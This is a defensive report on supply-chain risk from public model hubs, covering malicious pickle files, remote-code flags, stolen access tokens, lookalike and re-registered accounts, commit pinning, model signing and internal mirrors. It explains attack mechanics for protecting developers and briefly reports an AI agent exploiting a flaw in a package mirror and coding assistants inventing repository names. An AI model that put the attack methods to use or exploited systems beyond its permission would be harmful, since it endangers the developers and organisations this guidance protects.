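# Supply-chain risk from public machine-learning model hubs: untrusted code, access tokens and supplier oversight

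## What a model hub is and what happens when you load from it

A model hub is a public online service where anyone can publish and download machine-learning models and datasets. Training a large model takes more computing power than most organisations can pay for, so developers download an existing one and adapt it. Hugging Face, a company founded in 2016, runs the best-known hub. ModelScope and OpenCSG are smaller hubs, and PyTorch Hub serves users of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

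Security specialists class loading models from a public hub as a supply-chain risk, because an attacker who cannot break into an organisation directly can reach it through something it takes in from outside. One line of Python code downloads and opens a stranger's files, and opening them can let an attacker run any code they choose with the permissions of the program that opened them. This is called arbitrary code execution.

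A hub stores everything in repositories. Each repository holds one published model or dataset, with its data files, configuration, description and any code. Its publisher is the person or organisation whose account controls it. Publishers can change a repository at any time, and each change creates a new revision. A user can request a revision by its commit hash, a long string of letters and digits that identifies one fixed version, or by a branch name such as "main", which points to whatever the publisher put there last. The same line of code can therefore fetch different files from one day to the next if it uses a branch name.

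### What a hub holds, and how much of it

Most of the data in a model repository is weights, the numbers that training produced. A publisher can also add configuration files, code, a descriptive "model card" and evaluation results (IlSoftware.it, *NVIDIA acquista Hugging Face?*, 2026). Weights can run to terabytes, so Hugging Face stores them separately and keeps only a small pointer file in the version history. A reviewer reading that history can therefore see that the pointer changed, but not what the new weights contain.

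Some models include their own code for a legitimate reason. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, explain that early neural networks used standard layers, which a configuration file could fully describe. A team that invents a new component now has to supply the Python code that computes it, or every user would have to rebuild the design themselves. Fewer than 2 per cent of Hugging Face's models include such code, but new designs are the most likely to need it.

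Hubs also hold datasets (tables, text, images, sound) and hosted applications, which Hugging Face calls Spaces. A Space runs on the hub's servers, and visitors use it through a browser. This exposes them to much less risk than loading a model does, unless they copy the program and run it on their own computers.

Siddiq and colleagues counted 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face (as of January 2026), 192,556 on OpenCSG and 68,736 on ModelScope. On 28 October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960, about 50% more. Counts of datasets and Spaces (hosted applications) are rougher. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn report, the hub has over 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces. But one mid-2026 version of Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* gives 2 million applications, and another gives 1.5 million datasets. Anyone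 who quotes a figure to an auditor should take it from the live counter and write down the date.

The rate at which new repositories appear matters more for security than the total. 凤凰网 reports that about 2 million were created in the first ten months of 2026, or more than 6,000 a day. In September, client software that identified itself as an AI agent created roughly one in seven of that month's new repositories. No staff could read them all, and a listing on a hub is not an approval.

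### Loading a model, step by step

Suppose a developer uses transformers, Hugging Face's loading library, which is software that fetches a repository and turns it into a usable object. When the developer calls its `from_pretrained` function with the name of a repository, the following happens.

1. The library sends the name to the hub. If the developer gave no revision, it requests the "main" branch, and the hub returns the commit hash to which "main" points at that moment. If the machine holds a hub login, the library attaches it to the request by default.
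2. It downloads the configuration, a short text file, and saves it in the cache, a folder in the developer's home directory that later loads reuse. Parsing this text runs nothing by itself. The text does determine what comes next, because it names the model's design.
3. If transformers already includes that design, it uses its own code. If not, the configuration points to Python files in the repository, or even in a different repository. The library imports them only if the developer has allowed it with the remote-code flag, `trust_remote_code`. Python executes a file as it imports it, so the publisher's code normally runs before the weights have arrived.
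4. The library fetches the weights and deserializes them. Deserialization means rebuilding a program object from a stored file. The safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of their layout. Pickle, Python's general-purpose format, holds instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can include calls to any function on the machine.
5. It loads the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces for the model. This too can come with the publisher's own code, under the same flag.

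A publisher's code can therefore run in step 3, through the import, if the flag is set. It can also run in step 4, without the flag, if a library or setting opens a pickle file without restrictions.

File names are a poor guide to what runs on a load. Siddiq and colleagues illustrate step 3 with DeepSeek-R1, a popular Chinese language model whose "configuration" includes a Python script. Of the 128,487 Python files in the repositories they collected, 67,009, just over half, could be reached from the points where loading begins. They traced possible paths through the code without running it, so the figure counts files that may run on a load.

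### Loading a dataset

To a developer, loading a dataset looks similar to loading a model. They call `load_dataset`, from Hugging Face's datasets library, with a repository name. The library requests a list of the files at the chosen revision. It picks a built-in reader, such as one for CSV, JSON or Parquet (a compact table format), based on the file extensions and any settings the publisher wrote at the top of the dataset's description page. Then it downloads the data files, unpacks any archives, parses the contents and saves them in the cache as tables that later loads open directly.

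On this path the publisher supplies data and the library supplies all the code, so it is much safer than loading a model with the flag on, though not perfectly safe. Older releases of the datasets library ran a Python "loading script" from the repository. A flaw in a reader can let a malformed file do more than its format permits, and the publisher's settings influence which files the library opens and how. Some datasets come as pickle files that the developer opens separately, which carries the same risk as step 4 above.

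Both developers and the hub itself open datasets. The hub does so on its processing workers, server processes that preview or convert each upload. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems began in its dataset-processing pipeline.

### What the code can read

Siddiq and colleagues write that imported modules run "with full system privileges", but elsewhere they say the modules have the privileges of any other local Python process. The second description is accurate. This helps defenders, because the publisher's code can read only what the developer's program can read, though on an ordinary laptop that is still a lot.

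The most relevant secret is the access token, a string that lets a program act on a hub as a user or organisation. Anyone who has the token can use it without a password. Its scope defines which repositories it can access and what it can do there. The consequences of misuse depend largely on whether that scope allows only reading or also writing.

| Secret | Where code finds it during a load | What a thief gains |
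|---|---|---|
| Hub token | A file that the hub's login command leaves in the home directory, or an environment variable | Private repositories; with write scope, the power to publish as the victim |
| Environment variables | The memory of the running program | Whatever the developer put there, often database passwords and keys for paid services |
| Cloud keys | Credential files in the home directory, or a local address from which programs on a cloud machine obtain temporary keys | Stored data, and computers at the victim's expense |
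| Keys for private source code | The home directory | The organisation's code, and perhaps the power to change it |

A model can also be loaded in a CI/CD pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and releases an organisation's software and holds the credentials to do so. A test that loads a small public model to check that a function works puts the publisher's code in the same environment as those credentials. The pipeline runs unattended, and a flag that someone set once stays set for every later run.

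### Three parties to trust

The user of a hub relies on the publisher, the hub and the makers of the loading library.

A user relies on the publisher to provide honest files and keep its account secure. A model's popularity is poor evidence of either. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models listed in a database of security reports from Protect AI, a security firm. They found 3,757 of these models, or 22.1 per cent, in the code of at least one open-source project. One text-sentiment classifier had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories, although scanners had flagged it for code execution through pickle. A flag does not prove that somebody planted a payload. Still, other people had trained 24 models from that classifier, and some of these kept the same unsafe format. A user who loads one of them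 also relies on the original classifier's publisher, whose name does not appear in the loading command.

The hub is responsible only for delivering files as the publisher uploaded them, showing the right name beside them, and keeping unauthorized users out of accounts. It does not vouch for what the files contain.

The makers of the library choose its defaults, including whether a pickle file opens without a warning and whether custom code needs a flag. Siddiq and colleagues divide the field into model creators, platforms and consumers, and largely treat these defaults as the platform's responsibility. Library makers are better treated as a separate group, because a library upgrade can change what code runs when a model is loaded, even if the repository has not changed. In the usage patterns that Nguyen and colleagues extracted, developers never checked where a model came from. They relied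 on the library's defaults or switched its protections off.

Hugging Face fills two of these roles, since it maintains the transformers and datasets libraries as well as the hub. PetaPixel's *Nvidia Goes All-In on Open AI Models* (2026) reports that the chip maker Nvidia agreed in September to buy the company, and that Nvidia had released more than 500 models on the hub. Nvidia would then be the publisher of those models and the owner of both the hub and the library. Users would have fewer suppliers to assess, but those suppliers would be less independent of each other.

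### Three ways to plant the code

Siddiq and colleagues describe three threat scenarios, and a different assumption fails in each.

In a malicious-copy attack, the attacker downloads a harmless model, adds a payload to its custom code and uploads the result to their own repository as an improved or compatible version. The attacker doesn't need access to anyone else's account, only a user who mistakes the copy for the original or a useful variant. Variants are common on hubs, so one more draws no attention. 凤凰网 reports more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

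Hijacking a trusted account is harder to do and much harder to notice. An attacker who gets a maintainer's password or token can put altered code into the genuine repository. The name, verified badge and download count are all real, and people rely on these when they decide to turn on the remote-code flag. Checking the publisher's identity does not help, but loading a fixed commit hash from before the takeover does.

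An attacker can tamper with files without changing the repository on the hub. They can alter the files in transit, for instance at a proxy or mirror that the organisation uses, or replace them in the cache after a download. The hub's web page then shows nothing wrong, and the altered copy runs on each later load, even with the network disconnected. Shared caches are especially risky because any member of a research group whose account can write to the shared folder can alter what the others load.

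Siddiq and colleagues base all three attacks on the remote-code flag, but an attacker can just as easily put a pickle file in a copied repository, a hijacked one or a cache. They add that publishers with little security training can cause harm unintentionally by leaving passwords in their code or fetching other components carelessly, mistakes that somebody else later exploits.

### How stolen tokens spread the code

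Code that runs on load can steal access tokens, and attackers can use stolen tokens to spread more malicious code, yet organisations often give the two problems to separate teams. Suppose an engineer at a respected laboratory tries out a malicious copy of a model on a laptop where she once logged in to the hub. The code reads her token and sends it to the attacker. If the token has write scope, the attacker can now add a malicious revision to the laboratory's own repository. Everyone whose program follows "main" and allows custom code receives that revision at the next load, and many of them have tokens that can be stolen too.

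There is better evidence for the first half of this loop, in which a model steals credentials, than for the second, in which an attacker publishes with a stolen token. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier studies that found pickle-based models in circulation that stole credentials or gave attackers remote control of the victim's machine. They include the hijacked token in their threat model but did not measure it. Publishing with a stolen token takes no technical skill, however, because tokens are made for publishing. The loop stops if no token is available when a model is loaded, or if the token cannot write, so limiting the scope of tokens is as much a defence against malicious models as inspecting the models.

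An attacker can poison a model by planting material in its training data, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears. Poisoning changes what the model outputs but doesn't run code on the machine that loads it, so a file can be safe to open and still contain a poisoned model.

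## Confirming a repository's identity and fixing its version

Most of the attacks described so far depend on a user loading the wrong repository, or the right one after an attacker has changed it. A team can catch many of these cases before opening any files by taking five steps the first time it uses a repository.

1. Confirm the publisher through its own website. Find the page where the publisher announces or documents the model, and follow its link to the hub. The hub's search box, a trending list and a colleague's message are all weaker starting points.
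2. Read the file list. Weights should be in safetensors. Python files, pickle files and scripts that a user would run by hand all need an explanation.
3. Record the full commit hash. The hub's file pages show only its first seven characters, but the record needs all 40, along with the date and the name of the person who checked.
4. Load by that hash. In transformers this means passing it as the `revision` argument in every call, because the model and the tokenizer load separately.
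5. Store an approved copy on the organisation's own systems, and load from there afterwards.

Teams are most likely to skip the first step, confirming the repository's identity, because the hub already shows a name, a description and a download count, all of which attackers have faked.

### Lookalike repositories and accounts

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small model that finds and masks personal information in text. On 7 May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation of it on Hugging Face, named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought these figures were almost certainly inflated, though the number of real downloads is unknown. Of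 the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two machine-like patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits.

The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The only difference was an instruction to download the whole repository and run a script from it. On Windows, the script installed malware that stole browser passwords, session cookies and other credentials. The usual protections, the remote-code flag and the safetensors format, would not have helped these victims because running a script by hand bypasses both.

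An account called 80AD also has a repository named privacy-filter, and its *OpenAI Privacy Filter* page repeats OpenAI's description. Copying a description does not prove malice, and nothing suggests that this repository is harmful. But a user who searches for the model by name has to choose between several near-identical pages, and can confirm which one OpenAI published only on OpenAI's website.

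Asking a coding assistant for the name is no safer. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that all six of the assistants' language models it tested sometimes invented the account that owned a GitHub repository, and that models from different companies made the same kinds of mistake. An attacker can register a name that assistants are likely to invent. The tests did not cover model hubs, but Hugging Face also identifies repositories by account and repository name.

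Attackers can also register a company's name before the company does. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* lists Hugging Face accounts that used the names of Visa, SpaceX, Ericsson and other companies. Several of the accounts hosted models with malicious code. One account, facebook-llama, imitated Meta's real account, meta-llama, and held a repository that relied on the remote-code flag to run the attacker's code.

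In a variant of this attack, the victims upload files to the attacker. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, describes a case (AML.CS0027) in which a security researcher created organisation accounts in the names of real companies. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS cases, dates the exercise to August 2023 and reports that employees found the fake account, joined it and uploaded private models. As the account's owner, the researcher could read and alter everything they uploaded, and he put working malware into a model for their colleagues to load.

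The researcher gives his own account in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024). Anyone could create an organisation under any unused name, with any e-mail address. The invitations came from Hugging Face itself, which made them look official. Some employees asked to join without being invited. A company can prevent most of this by registering its own name, even if it does not plan to publish, and by telling staff which account is genuine.

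Hugging Face offers organisations a verified badge, which its *Advanced Security* page describes as a feature of its paid team and enterprise plans, tied to an internet domain that the organisation has verified. A badge is useful evidence that the account belongs to the owner of that domain, but a missing badge is only weak evidence that it does not. In a forum post titled *Organization domain name denied even though I am from that organization*, a user complained that Hugging Face had refused a badge to one of their employer's two accounts and granted it to the other. Protect AI adds that a program that loads a model by name gets no indication of whether the publisher is verified.

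### Names that change hands

A name that is correct when checked can also belong to someone else a year later. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, its name became available again. Anyone could then register the name and publish a model at the old address.

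If an organisation deletes its account, programs that load its models start to fail, and somebody may notice. It is more dangerous when, after a merger or a change of brand, the organisation transfers its models to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody updates the name in them. If a stranger then registers the old account name, the redirect stops and the same programs fetch the stranger's files.

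Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both catalogues included models whose original owners had left Hugging Face. The researchers registered some of the abandoned names, published their own models there, and gained access to the machines that ran those models. On Google's service, they reached a container with limited permissions. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began daily scans that block models whose owners have disappeared. In September 2025, the researchers wrote that the underlying risk remained.

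Reused names affect Spaces too. According to *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a website that embeds someone's Space can end up showing another person's program at the same web address.

A team should repeat the identity check when a repository's address redirects. A transfer may be legitimate, but it means somebody else can now change the repository. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* page, one person can move a repository between organisations if they have administrator rights in the first and write access in the second.

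### What a commit hash guarantees

Git, the version-control system Hugging Face uses for repositories, calculates a commit hash from the contents of the files and the history before them, so changing a file gives the new revision a different hash. The pointer file for large weights contains their checksum, so the commit hash covers the weights indirectly.

Loading by hash protects against later changes, including changes by an attacker who has hijacked the publisher's account. If a stranger re-registers an abandoned name, the program either gets the files the team reviewed or stops with an error. Stopping is the right outcome, but an engineer in a hurry may delete the hash to get rid of the error. A team should investigate whenever loading by hash suddenly fails.

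The guarantee covers only the files in that one revision and does not establish that they are safe. A team that pins a malicious repository will load the same malicious files every time.

Pinning a model also does not pin Python files that its configuration loads from a second repository. Transformers has a separate setting for their version, `code_revision`. If the remote-code flag is on and this setting is empty, the library loads the code from the second repository's "main" branch. Whoever controls that repository can then change what runs. A reviewer who finds such a reference has to check the second repository as well and pin it by its own hash.

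Code can also fetch more code after it starts. The script in the privacy-filter imitation collected its instructions from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change what the script did without changing the repository or the hash.

A hash does not protect files after download, because loading libraries do not recalculate it each time they open a file from the cache. When teams approve a copy, they should calculate their own SHA-256 checksums, a standard fingerprint of a file's contents.

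An organisation can easily look for missing pins by searching its code for places that load a model without setting the `revision` argument. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) used the same check to analyse whether open-source projects fixed a model's version. Saraf and Balassiano advise searching default settings, comments and documentation too, because people copy model names from there. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes a missing pin as a fault in the program and recommends that teams change model versions only through their normal software change control.

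### What a signature proves

A commit hash shows that files have not changed since a reviewer recorded the hash, but it doesn't show who made them. Cryptographic signing provides part of that information. The main standard is the Model Signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The signing tool hashes each file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. It produces one small signature file, often called `model.sig`, which is distributed with the model. To verify the signature, a user's tool recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and checks who signed it.

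Publishers can sign with their own keys or certificates, or with Sigstore, a free service that does not require them to store a key. The publisher logs in, for example with a work e-mail address, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate and records the signature in a public log. Google (2025), which helped release version 1.0 of the signing library in April 2025, recommends Sigstore because most developers do not want to manage keys and because anyone can search the log for signatures on malicious files.

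A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular identity signed exactly these files. It doesn't prove that the files are harmless, and it is of little use if the user doesn't know which identity to expect, because an attacker can validly sign a malicious copy with their own e-mail address. Publishers therefore need to state their signing identity somewhere outside the hub. IBM's *Signature verification* page gives the address that IBM uses to sign its Granite models and the command for checking the signature. It also warns that verification requires a folder with no files added, removed or changed.

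| What happens | Loading by commit hash | Checking for the expected signer |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker hijacks the publisher's hub account and changes the model | The program still gets the old files | The check fails, unless the attacker can also sign as the publisher |
| A stranger re-registers an abandoned name | The program gets the old files or an error | The check fails on the stranger's files |
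| Somebody alters a cached or mirrored copy | No protection | The check fails, if the team repeats it before loading |
| The publisher itself is malicious | No protection | The check passes |

The first row depends on where the publisher's signing identity comes from. OpenSSF has described a design in which the hub signs each upload with the uploader's hub identity. Signing would then be automatic, so far more publishers would do it. But an attacker who took over a hub account might then be able to sign as its owner.

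Some publishers sign only a model's weights, so an attacker can still alter the templates and configuration around them, as *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates. Signing the whole release prevents that attack but is rare on open hubs, according to the same paper. Converting a model also invalidates its signature. Many people run quantized models, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory, and quantizing changes the file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every such change requires a new hash and a new signature.

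Some large publishers sign their models. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on signing and quantized models, NVIDIA signs every model in its own catalogue, NGC. Signed models carry a badge there. HiddenLayer reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting the standard. Few users check signatures, however. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto servers, found that verification at download remains a manual step. Red Hat ships a tool that can check a signature before a server program starts. For now, a signature is a good reason to prefer one publisher over another, but a rule that accepted only signed models would exclude most of what an open hub offers.

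### An internal mirror or direct download

An organisation that pins its models can still download them from the public hub each time. This costs little and gives engineers new models at once. However, a model becomes unavailable if its publisher deletes it, and every machine that loads a model needs access to the hub. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that production and other sensitive systems use a trusted internal copy, made only after the model has been scanned and verified.

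The security benefit of a mirror comes from storing only approved revisions. Many mirror products can work as a relay, which fetches whatever a user requests and keeps it for the next person. A relay saves bandwidth, but it will store malicious models as well as good ones.

Even a small model can take a lot of storage. OpenAI's Privacy Filter takes up 17.4 GB on the hub because its repository holds several versions of the weights. The time needed to compute checksums grows in proportion to file size. For most teams, staff time is the larger burden, since somebody has to review each request. Engineers who wait too long will download models on their own laptops instead.

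A waiting period gives other people time to discover a problem. HiddenLayer's dates give some idea of how long it should be. The privacy-filter imitation was less than a day old when it topped the trending list, so even a three-day wait would have stopped it. HiddenLayer also found six related repositories with nearly identical malicious scripts, which another account had uploaded on 24 April, 13 days before the report. A one-week wait would have let those through, and a two-week wait would only just have caught them. Two weeks is a reasonable default on this evidence, but the evidence comes from one campaign. Waiting also depends on other people examining the model, and nobody may ever examine an obscure one.

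The period should start when the team first records the hash. A publisher can set any date on a Git commit, so an old date does not show that a revision has been public for long.

Delaying updates also delays security fixes. If a publisher replaces a pickle file with safetensors or fixes a flaw in its custom code, a mirrored copy keeps the unsafe file or flawed code until someone updates it. The mirror also keeps a malicious model after the hub has removed it. Teams need a quick way to apply security fixes, a regular comparison of each approved copy with the publisher's current version, and a way to withdraw a copy everywhere.

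The mirror is an attractive target because every internal system trusts it. Willison (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, a product that organisations use to store and relay software packages. A mirror therefore needs prompt updates and few permissions. Only the approval job should be able to write to it, and the systems that load models should have read-only access. The list of approved checksums should sit on a different system, so that an attacker who takes over the mirror cannot change both the files and the list.

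The mirror is worthwhile for production systems and CI/CD pipelines despite these drawbacks. It probably isn't for a researcher who wants to try twenty models in an afternoon, for whom a pinned download in an isolated environment without credentials is a better fit.

### From a name to an approved copy

Suppose an engineer asks for "privacy-filter". The reviewer starts with the announcement on OpenAI's website, which links to the model's repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub. The Hugging Face link leads to openai/privacy-filter, so the reviewer can rule out the Open-OSS imitation and the 80AD copy.

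OpenAI's *privacy-filter* repository contains a 2.8 GB safetensors file, several small configuration and tokenizer files, a `model.sig` file, and two folders named `onnx` and `original`. It has no scripts at the top level, whereas the imitation had `loader.py` and `start.bat`, but the reviewer still opens both folders. OpenAI's sample code does not set the remote-code flag, which suggests that the transformers library already includes the model's architecture. The code does not set a revision either, so anyone who copies it loads whatever version is on the `main` branch.

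The latest commit on the page begins 7ffa9a0. The reviewer copies the full hash from the live page, and the engineer's test code becomes:

```python
AutoModelForTokenClassification.from_pretrained(
    "openai/privacy-filter",
    revision="<full 40-character hash>",
)
```

The tokenizer call gets the same argument.

OpenAI uploaded the signature, `model.sig`, before the latest commit, which changed the README file. If the signature covers the README, verification of the current revision will fail even if nothing is wrong. The reviewer can verify the revision that added the signature, then read the changes made since. The reviewer also has to find out which identity OpenAI signs with, since the announcement does not state it. If no OpenAI page gives it, the record should say "signature present, signer not confirmed".

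An isolated job then downloads and scans the pinned revision, and the reviewer records the results. After verification, the team can delete the unneeded `onnx` and `original` folders, which saves most of the 17.4 GB. The smaller folder no longer matches OpenAI's signature, so the team calculates SHA-256 checksums for the remaining files and signs the checksums with its own key. The current Python tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*, can also use a private Sigstore service, so the internal signature need not appear in a public log.

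When the two weeks are up, a second person checks the record and signs it off. It contains the following:

- the repository's name and the OpenAI page that links to it
- the full commit hash, and the date on which the reviewer recorded it
- the checksums and the result of the signature check
- the scan results
- both people's names and the date of the next review

The same record can later go into the supplier file for OpenAI as a publisher. The approval job copies the files to the mirror, in a folder named with the commit hash, and production code loads them from there. If the `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` environment variable is set on the production machines, the library raises an error when a file is missing, whereas it might otherwise fetch a replacement from the public hub.

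## Loading models without running the publisher's code

A pinned hash ensures that a program opens the same files each time, but those files can still run code. Whether they do depends on the format of the weights, the settings in the loading call, and how the library handles the configuration file. Leaving the remote-code flag off is a sound rule, and the only one many teams follow, but several flaws that researchers found in 2025 and 2026 show that it isn't enough.

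### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle can save almost any Python object, from a list to a trained model, so it writes a short program that rebuilds the object instead of using a fixed layout. Python executes that program when somebody loads the file, as Unit 42 explains.

A small interpreter inside Python reads the program one instruction at a time. Most instructions only produce numbers, text or lists, but one finds a function by name, importing its module if necessary, and another calls that function with arguments stored in the file. Legitimate model files use these two instructions to rebuild tensors, the grids of numbers that hold a model's weights, but a malicious file can use them to call a function that runs an operating-system command.

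Python makes such a file easy to produce. Any class can define a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with when the object is rebuilt. Pickle writes a reference to the function, along with the arguments, into the file without checking what the function does. The victim doesn't need the attacker's class, because the file refers only to the function, which usually comes with Python.

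The call finishes during loading, before the program receives an object it could check. The file can also contain a complete, working model, so the victim sees nothing unusual. It is hard to tell from a file's extension whether it contains a pickle. PyTorch's own files are containers with a pickle inside, and scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, uses pickle under extensions such as `.joblib`.

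### What weights-only loading restricts

PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has a `weights_only` setting that, when on, replaces the usual pickle interpreter with a restricted one. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) explains that this interpreter accepts only tensors and simple types such as numbers and text, and does not import modules named in the file. A file that requires anything else causes an error.

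With this restriction, the file no longer contains enough to rebuild a model, so the user has to supply the Python code for the model's design. If that code comes from the same untrusted repository, the user is no safer. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, the project's security policy, recommends distributing weights and code separately and warns that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code.

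PyTorch introduced the `weights_only` setting in version 1.13 and made `weights_only=True` the default in 2.6. Programs that pass `weights_only=False` still use the unrestricted interpreter, so a team that searches its code for missing revisions should also search for this argument.

Researchers have also found ways around the restriction:

- **CVE-2025-32434.** (A CVE number identifies one publicly recorded flaw.) In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even with `weights_only=True`. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates it 9.3 out of 10 and gives 2.6.0 as the fixed version. According to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, which reproduces the finder's report, PyTorch's own documentation had described the setting as safe. The people at risk were therefore those who had followed the advice.
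- **CVE-2026-24747.** The restricted interpreter did not check some instructions properly. It let a file apply an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object, and declare a different amount of data from what the file contained. Either could corrupt the program's memory and perhaps let the attacker run code. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates it 8.8 and gives 2.10.0 as the fixed version.

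A team can't count on its tools to report these old versions. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of Debian Linux, versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable. The OSV entry names the affected package `pytorch`, but the package people install with Python's installer is called `torch`. A dependency checker that relied on this entry alone would miss a vulnerable copy, so it is worth checking the installed version by hand.

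### What a safetensors file contains

Safetensors does not use an interpreter. The file begins with a header in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, which gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The numbers follow in one block. To load the file, a library parses the header, checks that the positions are valid and reads the numbers. The format has no instruction for finding or calling a function, so it has no equivalent of flaws like CVE-2025-32434.

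The header can also hold optional metadata as pairs of text labels and text values. The format gives these values no effect, but a library that reads them can still use them dangerously, and at least one library has done so.

Many repositories contain both a safetensors file and an older pickle file with the same weights. In transformers, a user can pass `use_safetensors=True`, which makes the load fail if there is no safetensors file, so the library can't fall back on the pickle. It is unclear how often loads will fail for this reason. Siddiq and colleagues cite a 2025 study of about two million Hugging Face models that reported only 6.6 per cent adoption of safetensors, but the popular models that most teams want are more likely to have a safetensors file.

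### How much custom code the hubs hold

The safetensors format prevents weight files from running code when they are loaded, but it doesn't cover Python files in the repository. The `trust_remote_code` flag controls whether transformers runs those files. If the flag is not set, transformers can ask the person at the terminal whether to run the code. It is better to pass `trust_remote_code=False` explicitly, so that a model that needs custom code fails to load with an error.

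Siddiq and colleagues have made the largest study of this code so far. They began with a list of 15 model hubs and kept the five that were public, could be searched by program and allowed custom code. Two of these are small hubs, OpenMMLab, which publishes computer-vision models, and PyTorch Hub, which loads models from GitHub. They counted a repository if it had Hugging Face's `custom_code` tag or contained a file with one of the names that loading libraries look for. They counted every repository on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

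The paper counts 46,097 repositories, which it rounds to "around 45,000". Most are on Hugging Face, where the number of new ones rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Nearly two thirds of them are for text generation.

The total may be too high. OpenCSG added a feature in 2024 for copying repositories from other hubs in bulk, so some of its models may be duplicates. A repository may also contain a file with the right name without needing that file to load.

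The researchers then ran three static analysers, which look for weaknesses in code without running it. Bandit and Semgrep mostly match known risky patterns, while CodeQL also traces how data moves through a program. The researchers also ran YARA, which compares files with signatures of known malware. The table shows the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool flagged something.

| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
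|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 (1.74% of all) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% | none | 11.53% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% | none | 75.00% |

Among the three large hubs, ModelScope had the smallest share of repositories flagged by Bandit but the largest share flagged by Semgrep. The percentages for the two small hubs are based on only 16 and 26 repositories.

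Most of the tools' findings are also minor. On Hugging Face, 74,298 of Bandit's findings, or 78 per cent, were `assert` statements, which are routine checks that rarely matter for security. Another 10,097 were "hard-coded passwords", which Bandit reports when code assigns text to a variable with a name like "password", "secret" or "token". Many of these are probably false alarms, because language-model code often uses "token" in variable names to refer to the units of text that a model processes. The same confusion may explain why 98 per cent of CodeQL's findings on Hugging Face, 34,132 in all, concerned the unsafe comparison of secrets.

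On Hugging Face, Semgrep found 1,737 cases of code that deserializes untrusted data, mainly through pickle, and 517 cases of code that may execute text as a program. Bandit found 3,803 cases of code that downloads from the hub without specifying a version, so pinning a repository to one version does not always pin everything its code loads.

The paper's evidence of malware is weak. Its conclusion describes most of the malicious code found as checks for virtual machines, which malware uses to avoid analysis. But 83 per cent of YARA's matches on Hugging Face were to a signature for a 3D-graphics file format, and according to the results section, the matches are not clear evidence of malware. The researchers also ran four scanners that look mainly at model files, which found nothing in the code that runs on loading. Such scanners are not designed to examine a repository's Python, so a clean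 result is weak evidence that the code is safe.

The study's findings are best read as a description of code quality. Tens of thousands of repositories run code when they load, and some of that code is carelessly written, but nobody has shown how much of it is malicious.

### What developers think the flag does

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 discussions about the flag and its PyTorch Hub equivalent, `trust_repo`, from GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forum, and sorted them by the kind of problem people described. The categories are a rough guide, because two of the researchers agreed only moderately when they first judged separately which posts were relevant.

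Some developers thought the flag only allowed the library to read a model's metadata. Others confused it with the `revision` argument and believed that setting one made setting the other unnecessary, but fixing the revision does not affect whether the program runs the publisher's Python.

Many posts were about getting a model to work. The `trust_remote_code` flag did not always pass through higher-level functions to the code that needed it, and some managed cloud services did not support it. Other developers refused to turn it on, or had to leave it off because a public leaderboard banned it. Some of them copied the model's Python files into their own project or edited the library to skip the check. Either way, the publisher's code still runs, so the risk remains, and a search for `trust_remote_code` will no longer find it. Copying the code is a good solution only if somebody reads it first.

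The five hubs offered little protection when the researchers checked in October 2025. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed each contribution, Hugging Face scanned uploads automatically, and the other three had no documented scanning. None of the five ran custom code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine.

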